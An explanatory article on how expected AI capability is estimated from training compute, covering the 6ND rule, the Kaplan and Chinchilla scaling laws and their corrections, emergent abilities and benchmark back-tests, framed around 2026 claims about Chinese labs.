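# Expected AI capability for a given training compute: how the baseline is built and why it shifts

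## What it means to expect a capability from a given amount of compute

A compute baseline is an estimate of how capable an AI model should be, given the amount of computation ("compute") used to train it. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Developers rely on this pattern when they plan a new model. Politicians, investors and journalists also rely on it, usually without a formula, when they say that a laboratory has built a better model than they would expect from its compute.

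In 2026, claims that a model is more capable than its training compute would suggest are mostly about Chinese laboratories. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, cites a White House estimate that the United States holds 74% of the world's compute. The article also cites a Stanford report from earlier in the year that put Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead of the one from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Such results alarm people whose investments or policies depend on the importance of compute. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports the argument of Anika Somaia, a Google DeepMind employee, that export controls and the race to build data centres both assume that computing power determines capability. Liu (2026),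 in *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*, also connects Kimi K3's strength to doubts about whether the export controls work.

Some of the people who make the claim suspect theft. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency alleged that six Chinese companies had trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and that this had let DeepSeek understate what its training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model and acquiring servers with Nvidia's latest chips. Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, credits the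 Chinese laboratories with more efficient algorithms, which they needed because they had fewer chips.

Those two accusations have different consequences for a baseline. A company that distils benefits from computation somebody else did, so its model can beat the baseline even if outsiders know the company's own compute exactly. If the company instead has chips that outsiders didn't count, their compute estimate is too low, and the model may not exceed the baseline for its true compute. The evidence for either accusation is hard to judge from outside. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers see no evidence for the distillation claim. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, reports that distillation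 cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

It makes little sense to argue about the cause of an excess before measuring it, which requires figures for the model's compute and its capability.

### Counting the compute

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and adjusts the parameters to make it better at predicting the next token. The average error of these predictions is called the loss. In post-training, the developer then tunes the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as programming.

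The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Totals run to 25 or more digits, so researchers write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵ (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). In *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, gives the common definition of training compute as the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system. This excludes failed runs and small experiments, though a laboratory needs chips for those too.

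For most language models a short rule gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for the database, explains the 6. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many, for a total of about six.

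Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, illustrates the rule. It has 405 billion parameters, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that pre-training used 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Meta gives. For GPT-3, an older and much smaller run with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³.

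Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N must be the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion tokens. The training compute is therefore 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give a figure about 31 times too high.

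When a developer does not publish N and D, researchers can estimate training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed, and the share of that peak the run achieved, which is typically 30 to 50% in large runs. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because that share is often a guess. For Meta's earlier Llama 3 70B, it used both methods, got 6.3 × 10²⁴ from the operation count and 9.8 × 10²⁴ from the hardware, and recorded a value in between.

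Distilled models don't fit this approach well. For example, Google made Gemini 1.5 Flash by distilling its larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for Flash and notes only that it "implicitly includes" the larger model's compute.

### Plotting scores against compute

Capability usually means a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. To build a baseline, researchers plot each model's score against its training compute. They put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies it by ten, because on an ordinary axis a single very large model would leave all the others bunched together at the left.

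The points tend to follow an S-shape. At the lower end, models guess. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI found that most models below 10²⁴ FLOP hardly beat random chance. At the upper end, few questions remain to be won. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scores 94.8% on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and the 405-billion model, with about six times the compute, reaches 96.9%. Between the two ends, the curve is close to a straight line:

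expected score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

The slope, b, is the number of points a model gains when its compute grows tenfold. In Epoch AI's data, it is about 12 on GPQA Diamond and about 17 on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The residual is the model's actual score minus its expected score. When people say that a model is better than its compute allows, they mean, or should mean, that its residual is positive.

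Even a single developer's models do not show an exact relationship between training compute and capability. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter Llama model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, so some of the smaller models' capability comes from compute that the 6ND rule does not count toward their training.

### Three ways to state one excess

If a model scores 60% on a benchmark where the trend line gives 55% for its training compute, the simplest measure of its excess is the residual, 5 points.

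The second way is the compute-equivalent gap, the factor by which the model's compute would have to grow for the line to reach 60%. It equals 10^(residual/slope), where the slope is the number of points scores rise for each tenfold increase in compute. The steeper the line, the smaller the gap for a given residual. With a 5-point residual, the gap is 10^(5/10), or about 3.2 times the compute, if the slope is 10 points, and 10^(5/20), or about 1.8 times, if it is 20.

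An excess can also be stated in months, as the time the line would take to rise to the model's score. The line rises because developers find ways to reach the same score with less compute each year. The conversion requires a rate, so suppose, again using an invented figure, that the compute needed for a given score falls to a third of its previous level every year.

| Points gained per tenfold compute | Excess in points | Compute-equivalent gap | Excess in months |
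|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 1.8 times | about 6 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.2 times | about 13 |
| 2 | 5 | 316 times | about 63 |

The last row comes from near the top of the S-curve, where the line is almost flat. A handful of extra correct answers there becomes a compute gap of hundreds of times and a five-year lead, neither of which is credible. The first two rows show a more common problem, in which a writer can often make the excess sound large or small by choosing the benchmark and the unit.

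When news reports say a model is some number of months behind, they usually mean behind a leading model, regardless of the compute used to train either one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, for instance, cites an Epoch AI finding that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. To turn that gap into an excess, one also needs the delay expected from the laboratory's compute. If its compute implied a delay of twelve months, a delay of six would be an excess of six months. For a laboratory with as much compute as the leaders, the same six-month delay would be a shortfall.

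### What an error in the compute estimate does

The residual depends on the compute figure as much as on the score, and outsiders often have to estimate the compute. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% range from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, a more than fivefold spread.

Suppose a model with this uncertainty is 5 points above the line at the central estimate of its compute. Expected capability rises with compute, so the excess is larger than 5 points if the true compute is below the estimate and smaller if it is above. The table gives both slopes from the invented case.

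| True compute (FLOP) | Excess, 10 points per tenfold | Excess, 20 points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 9.1 points (8.1 times the compute) | 13.2 points (4.6 times) |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5 points (3.2 times) | 5 points (1.8 times) |
| 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 points (1.5 times) | −1.4 points (0.85 times) |

On the steeper line the gap changes sign, and a model that looked better than expected for its compute is slightly worse than expected. Measured in points, the error in the gap grows with the slope. An error in the compute estimate changes the compute-equivalent gap by the same factor on every benchmark, so if the true compute is twice the estimate, the gap halves.

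Some estimates of training compute are much less certain than the one for GPT-4. Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by confidence, and the 90% ranges for its three grades extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. On a line that rises 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, these ranges correspond to about 5, 10 and 15 points either way. The invented model's 5-point excess is therefore about as large as the uncertainty in the best grade, which Epoch AI gives to figures that developers report directly. Many entries are based on much less information. For the Chinese model GLM-4, Epoch AI knew only that pre-training had used "ten trillions of tokens". It took the parameter count from a speculative estimate of 200 billion and gave the result a range of a factor of 10 either way.

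Benchmark scores are uncertain, which adds to the uncertainty in the compute figure. Epoch AI lists Llama 3.1 405B at 51% on GPQA Diamond, with a standard deviation of about 3 points.

Circular estimates cause a subtler error. When nobody knows a model's size, data or hardware, researchers sometimes infer its compute from its benchmark scores by reading the fitted curve backwards. The model then lands near the line by construction. Epoch AI marks these entries and warns analysts to leave them out of any study of benchmarks and compute. Likewise, in a dispute over a single laboratory, an estimate of its compute counts as evidence only if it does not come from the model's scores.

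### Expected by which line?

A baseline depends on the date, the task and the set of models used to build it, so even perfect figures for compute and scores would not produce a single baseline.

The capability to expect from a given amount of training compute depends on the date, because methods improve. In Epoch AI's data, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 33% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly. Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024, answered 45% with well under half of GPT-4's estimated compute. It would score well above a line fitted to 2023 models, but a year of ordinary progress may account for all of the difference.

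The task matters because developers focus on different skills. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B trails Llama 3.1 70B on GPQA Diamond, 38% to 45%, but leads it on the hardest MATH problems, 43% to 39%. Two months after Llama 3.1, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, with almost the same estimated compute as Llama 3.1 70B. It scored 58% on those MATH problems, 19 points above Llama. A model that scored 5 points above the level expected for its compute on that test would therefore not be unusual.

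Readers are least likely to see which models were included. Epoch AI could not include many top performers, including OpenAI's o1, because it had no compute estimates for them, so its line describes the models whose developers published enough detail. Analysts also decide how efficient a model must be to count as a fair comparison. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the compute of leading models from 2024, it fitted the curve only to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Leaving out less efficient models raises the line, so a model that was 5 points above the old line may be on the new one.

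## 2017 to 2022: scaling laws that predict loss from compute

Before researchers plotted benchmark scores against training compute, they looked for scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss. A scaling law is the simplest kind of compute baseline, because a laboratory can train dozens of small models that differ only in size and amount of training data. Loss is usually measured in nats. At a loss of 2 nats, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

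### From data to compute

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger shares of the same data. The work, at the Chinese company Baidu, took about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields the error followed the same formula, in which D is the amount of training data and k and p depend on the task:

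error = k / D^p

This is a power law, so every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. For speech recognition the exponent p was about 0.3, so a doubling removed about 19% of the errors. For language models that predict whole words it was only 0.066, and a doubling removed about 4% of the loss.

Hestness and colleagues also tried different model designs and training algorithms. The better ones lowered the whole curve but left p almost the same. In one test on text, a different training algorithm cut the loss by about 5% at every data size. If that holds generally, a laboratory with a better design or algorithm will keep its loss lower than others' by a constant percentage as everyone scales up.

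Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, brought in model size and compute. They trained transformers, the design behind most large language models since, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted separate power laws for parameters, tokens and compute. With compute C in FLOP, the last of these is:

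loss = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, provided the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of the extra compute should go to a larger model. Under their fit, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

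Developers followed the advice, and many of the largest models of the next two years differed greatly in size but trained on about the same amount of text. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, but trained on slightly fewer tokens: 270 billion, or about half a token per parameter.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division of compute by three methods. They trained models of fixed size for different lengths of time, then compared models of different sizes at equal compute, and finally fitted one formula to all the results:

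loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Nobody can guess every next word, so some error remains however large the model is. Kaplan's formula has no such floor, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the loss must flatten out before zero. A / N^α is the loss that comes from having too few parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B / D^β is the loss that comes from training on too little text. Adding these two terms assumes that more data lowers the loss of a small model exactly as much as that of a large one.

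To find the best split of a fixed budget, start from the 6ND rule for training compute C. Once C is fixed, a choice of N also determines D, which is C / 6N. The loss then depends on N alone:

loss = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

A larger N makes the middle term smaller and the last term larger. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

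−αA / N^(α+1) + βB × (6 / C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives a simple condition:

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

At the best split, then, moving 1% of the budget from parameters to tokens gains exactly as much as it costs. Solving for N gives:

N = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C / 6)^(β/(α+β))

D equals C / 6N and grows as C^(α/(α+β)). With the published constants, N grows as C^0.46 and D as C^0.54, so a training run with ten times the compute should use a model about 2.9 times as large and about 3.5 times as many tokens. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49 for N, and Hoffmann and colleagues summarised all three results as a rule that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

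Putting the best N and D back into the formula leaves a relationship between loss and compute alone:

lowest loss = E + K / C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α+β)

K is a constant. The equation is a baseline in the sense used above, except that it predicts a loss instead of a score. With the published constants, γ is about 0.155, so ten times the compute removes 30% of the loss above the floor.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

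DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The new analysis implied that the same compute would have produced a better model at about a quarter of the size. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

The table gives the loss that the formula predicts for each model, using the unrounded constants (E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849) because rounding them noticeably changes the predictions. The last row gives each model's measured score on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects on which random guessing scores 25%.

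| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Floor (E) | 1.6934 | 1.6934 |
| Loss from limited parameters | 0.0532 | 0.0852 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.2206 | 0.1423 |
| Predicted loss | 1.967 | 1.921 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.032 nats relative to Gopher's, and its additional training data lowers it by 0.078, for a net reduction of 0.046. This raises the typical probability assigned to the correct token only from 14.0% to 14.6%. But according to the formula, a model with the best split of compute between size and training data would reach Gopher's loss with about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a third of what Gopher used.

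A compute baseline built in 2021 from models like Gopher would have underestimated Chinchilla's MMLU score by 7.6 points, even though DeepMind used no hidden chips or distillation. In an earlier survey, 73 forecasters predicted the best MMLU score as of June 2023. Their average forecast was 63.4%, which Chinchilla passed in March 2022.

The change in the split probably doesn't account for all 7.6 points. Chinchilla also had a newer training algorithm, a more precise stored copy of its parameters and a slightly different tokenizer. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, the new algorithm and the more precise copy lowered the loss without any change in the split. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at this scale.

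### Why the two laws disagreed

The best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 in Kaplan's law and about 0.50 in Hoffmann's, so the gap between the two is small for a modest run but widens as compute increases. From 10²¹ FLOP to Chinchilla's budget, the best size grows by a factor of about 105 under Kaplan's law and about 24 under Hoffmann's. At 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of roughly the best size under each law, 4.74 billion parameters for Kaplan's and 2.80 billion for their own, and the smaller model reached a lower loss.

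They suspected that the cause was the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models, so shorter runs stopped before the rate had come down.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation and found that it accounts for very little. They reproduced Kaplan's setup, corrected it one step at a time over more than 900 training runs, and refitted the exponent after each correction. Their starting exponent is higher than Kaplan's published 0.73 because that figure already includes an adjustment for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between parameter updates. Without the adjustment, Kaplan's exponent is 0.88.

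| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left that layer out of their compute count. This makes little difference in large models, but the layer accounted for about 90% of the compute in the smallest ones, so the count understated how much compute small models used. Their warmup, the opening phase of a run when the learning rate climbs from zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which is more than some of the small models should have trained on in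 total. Their batches were also so large that some small models received only a few hundred updates.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar answer mostly by calculation. They used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial results for models of Kaplan's sizes. Like Kaplan, they left out the embedding parameters, which link the vocabulary to the model's internal numbers. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the constants. They then trained five tiny models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they omitted the embeddings. They missed the warmup problem, which may be why they arrived at Kaplan's adjusted figure and not the raw 0.88.

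These errors in how small models were counted and tuned affect the loss as well as the split. In Porian and colleagues' smallest runs, shortening the warmup and tuning the other settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats, about ten times the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. The same changes hardly helped at larger scales, so a curve fitted to badly tuned small models is too steep, and extending it overestimates how well large models will do. Only the fully tuned runs gave a loss curve that extrapolated well. Porian and colleagues tested it by training one more model, with 901 million parameters and about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and its loss fell on the predicted trend.

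### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

The Chinchilla constants had problems too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues did not have the original data, so for *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) they recovered 240 data points from a chart in the Chinchilla paper by converting the colour of each dot back into a loss. Fitting the same formula to these points gave E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085 and β = 0.366.

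They found two causes for the difference. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set of 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the data points when it should have added them up. A lead author on the Chinchilla paper confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the published range for the exponent of N was so narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues put it between 0.454 and 0.455, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to establish, and they had fewer than 500.

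Running Gopher and Chinchilla through each version of the constants shows how much the errors matter.

| Constants | Gopher's loss | Chinchilla's loss | Difference | Best model for Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.993 | 1.937 | 0.057 | 32 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens |
| Published, unrounded | 1.967 | 1.921 | 0.046 | 41 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens |
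| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.000 | 1.974 | 0.026 | 73 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |

The refitted formula gives an optimal model almost identical to the one DeepMind built, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the published formula implied about 70, which contradicted the paper's own model and its other two methods. All three versions of the formula predict that Chinchilla beats Gopher, but the refit nearly halves the lead. With the refitted constants, a model that splits its compute well between parameters and training tokens needs half of Gopher's compute to match it, compared with a third under the unrounded published constants. Correcting the error in the curve fit therefore reduces the compute-equivalent gap for this pair of models from about 3 to about 2.

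Even with the corrected law, Besiroglu and colleagues could only place the best ratio between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP and above, the scale of today's largest. This uncertainty affects predicted loss less than the range suggests, because loss changes little near the best ratio. With the unrounded published constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.003 higher than that of the model predicted to be best, which is 40% smaller.

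Few other scaling laws have been checked this thoroughly, and many could not be. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Only 19 supplied their analysis code, 23 did not describe how they optimised the fit, and 15 did not explain how they counted parameters or FLOP, the choice that had misled Kaplan's readers. Only 13 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. The survey also found no agreement on how far a law can be trusted beyond the data it was fitted to. Another survey, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), warns that the choice of fitting algorithm, error measure and starting values can change a study's conclusions.

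Newer work has measured how well these formulas extrapolate. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which, as in Kaplan's, the effects of model size and data interact. On the paper's main dataset, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The new formula was much more accurate than Chinchilla's inside the range, but had almost the same error far outside it.

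### Why a loss law belongs to one recipe

Kaplan and colleagues warned that some of their constants depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. Loss is an average per token, and labs split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a page into 500 tokens with a loss of 2.0 nats per token, and another splits the same page into 400 tokens with a loss of 2.5. Both have a total loss of 1,000 nats and predict the page equally well, but the second model's loss per token is 25% higher.

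Researchers can remove this effect by measuring error per byte of text, but the result still depends on the text. Hoffmann and colleagues used this measure to compare Chinchilla with Jurassic-1, a 178-billion-parameter model from AI21 Labs. Chinchilla's error was 0.34 bits per byte on computer code and 1.11 on mathematics exercises. It had a lower error than Jurassic-1 on most collections of text but a clearly higher one on a set of chat logs, 1.03 against 0.86. Hoffmann and colleagues gave these comparisons less weight because a model may have seen some of the test text during training. When a laboratory reports a loss on its own mixture of text, outsiders cannot compare it with another laboratory's figure.

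The constants also reflect the quality of the data, the design of the model and the training algorithm. GPT-3 and Gopher came from different laboratories, and each trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher is larger, but the Chinchilla formula puts their losses only 0.009 nats apart. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and Gopher 60.0%. Going from Gopher to Chinchilla improved the predicted loss by about five times as much as going from GPT-3 to Gopher, but improved the MMLU score by only half as much. The formula contains only N and D, so it leaves out any other differences between GPT-3 and Gopher.

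The best split of compute between model size and amount of training data may depend on the dataset. DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 for model size on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the dataset's quality. Porian and colleagues got about 0.52 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek trained its models on some of the text more than once.

A developer may also have good reason to accept a higher loss than the lowest its training compute could reach. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss at a fixed budget. Smaller models take less compute to run, so many developers now train them on far more text than that. Suppose DeepMind had spent Chinchilla's compute on 17.5 billion parameters and 5.6 trillion tokens. The refitted formula gives that model a loss of 1.994, almost as high as Gopher's, but it would need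 only about a quarter of Chinchilla's compute per generated token. A baseline that counts only training compute would rate the model as a failure because it leaves out this saving.

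## 2022 to 2025: from loss to benchmark scores

A loss law predicts how well a model guesses the next token on average, but people who compare laboratories quote benchmark scores. The loss covers all kinds of text, and the skill a benchmark tests may account for a tiny part of it. Benchmarks also often give no credit for nearly right answers. As compute grows, a model's loss can therefore fall steadily while its score on a particular test stays at the level of guessing, then rises a long way within one tenfold increase in compute.

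### Sudden jumps in ability

Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger ones do. Several of their examples come from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tasks. On its arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until their training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³. On MMLU, the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less scored no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ scored much higher.

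A line fitted to the small models would have had a slope of about zero, suggesting that more compute does not help. GPT-3's developers nearly drew this wrong conclusion about Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Their largest model did no better than chance, and they suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google later got above chance with PaLM, a model of much the same design with 540 billion parameters, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

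The first laboratory to train a model past such a threshold will show an excess over any line drawn through earlier models, even if it has no special method and no hidden chips. The threshold also differs between model families (about fivefold between GPT-3 and LaMDA on arithmetic), and Wei and colleagues expect better data to lower it.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were still near random, so the models were getting better at the tasks before their scores rose. But the loss did not predict the compute at which the scores would start to rise.

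### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose that the loss on the answer tokens falls smoothly as models grow. A model then gives the correct token a probability of e^(−loss). If an answer has L tokens, the test accepts only a fully correct answer, and errors on different tokens are independent, the accuracy is:

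accuracy = (e^(−loss))^L = e^(−L × loss)

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, but the curves from this formula look like the published ones. The table applies the formula to a five-token answer and assumes, for illustration only, that ten times the compute halves the loss.

| Training compute | Loss per answer token | Chance that a token is correct | Average correct tokens out of 5 | Fully correct answers |
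|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1.6 | 20% | 1.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 times | 0.8 | 45% | 2.2 | 1.8% |
| 100 times | 0.4 | 67% | 3.4 | 13.5% |
| 1,000 times | 0.2 | 82% | 4.1 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 times | 0.1 | 90% | 4.5 | 60.7% |

The number of correct tokens rises from the start, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero for the first two rows and then rises sharply. The smallest model would get about one answer in 3,000 right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test.

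Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped when they accepted only exact answers, but performance improved smoothly when they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under exact-match scoring. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed jumps occurred under one of two scoring rules: one requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability.

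They also rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. Du, Zeng and colleagues object to this test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), because a Brier score can improve without any gain in ability. They describe two models that give the same probabilities whatever the question, so neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one, but one has a Brier score of 1.5 and the other 0.75, where lower is better. With four options, a model that is always certain of option A would score 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25% would score 0.75.

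Du and colleagues conclude that some abilities appear abruptly once a model's pre-training loss falls below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks among those where performance still jumps under other metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the reported jumps are artefacts, so they did not rule out that others are real.

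Whichever side is right, steep accuracy curves complicate comparisons between laboratories. In the table, halving the loss adds less than 2 points to the smallest model's score but about 24 points to the score of the model with 1,000 times the compute. The same improvement in training methods could therefore look negligible or large, depending on where a model is on the curve.

### Owen's back-test

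In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023), David Owen measured how well training compute predicts benchmark scores. He gathered results for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute.

Developers had divided their compute between parameters (N) and training tokens (D) in different ways, so Owen first converted each model's compute into "scaled compute". He put the model's N and D into a scaling law to predict its loss, then calculated how much compute a model with the best split would need to reach that loss. Gopher's scaled compute, for example, is about a third of its actual compute under the unrounded Chinchilla constants and about half under the corrected ones. Any error in the scaling law therefore shifts models along the horizontal axis.

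He then fitted an S-curve to the scores:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × log(scaled compute)))

The constant a sets where the curve begins to rise, and b sets how steeply it rises. Owen kept the curves this simple because most tasks had only tens of data points. He tested each curve by fitting it without the largest models' results, then comparing its predictions with those results.

In tests on MMLU and a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, predictions of whole-benchmark scores were off by an average of 6 percentage points for models with up to ten times the compute of those used to make the predictions. The error grew with larger jumps in compute. Predicting far ahead from weak models alone was also hard, because their scores lie on the flat part of the curve.

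A score 6 points above such a prediction is therefore unremarkable, because 6 points is the average error for models under no suspicion. If the errors followed a bell curve, about one prediction in 20 would miss by more than 15 points.

Differences between laboratories that a loss law leaves out can cause errors of this size. GPT-3 and Gopher have almost the same predicted loss and therefore similar scaled compute, but Gopher scores 16 points higher on MMLU, so any smooth curve has to miss at least one of them by about 7 points.

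Single tasks were much harder to predict. Owen's curves did better than chance or a task's average score, and more than half of the tasks had errors below 10%. But some tasks, particularly multiple-choice ones, had far larger errors, and a few followed no S-curve. Averaging over many tasks hides this variation, because jumps at different levels of compute blend into a gentle slope. A laboratory's advantage on one test is therefore weaker evidence than the same advantage on a broad benchmark.

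Owen also forecast how much compute a model would need to score 80% on BIG-Bench, which he took as human level. His curve reached that score at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, and he gave a 90% chance of reaching it by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The eightfold gap between these figures gives an idea of how uncertain the required compute remained, even for a broad average.

### A separate line for each model family

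Owen fitted one curve to models from many developers. For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected scores for 77 openly available models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. A model that does well on one of these benchmarks usually does well on the others, so they took a different approach from Owen and used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying factors. This method finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second that captures the most of what remains, and so on.

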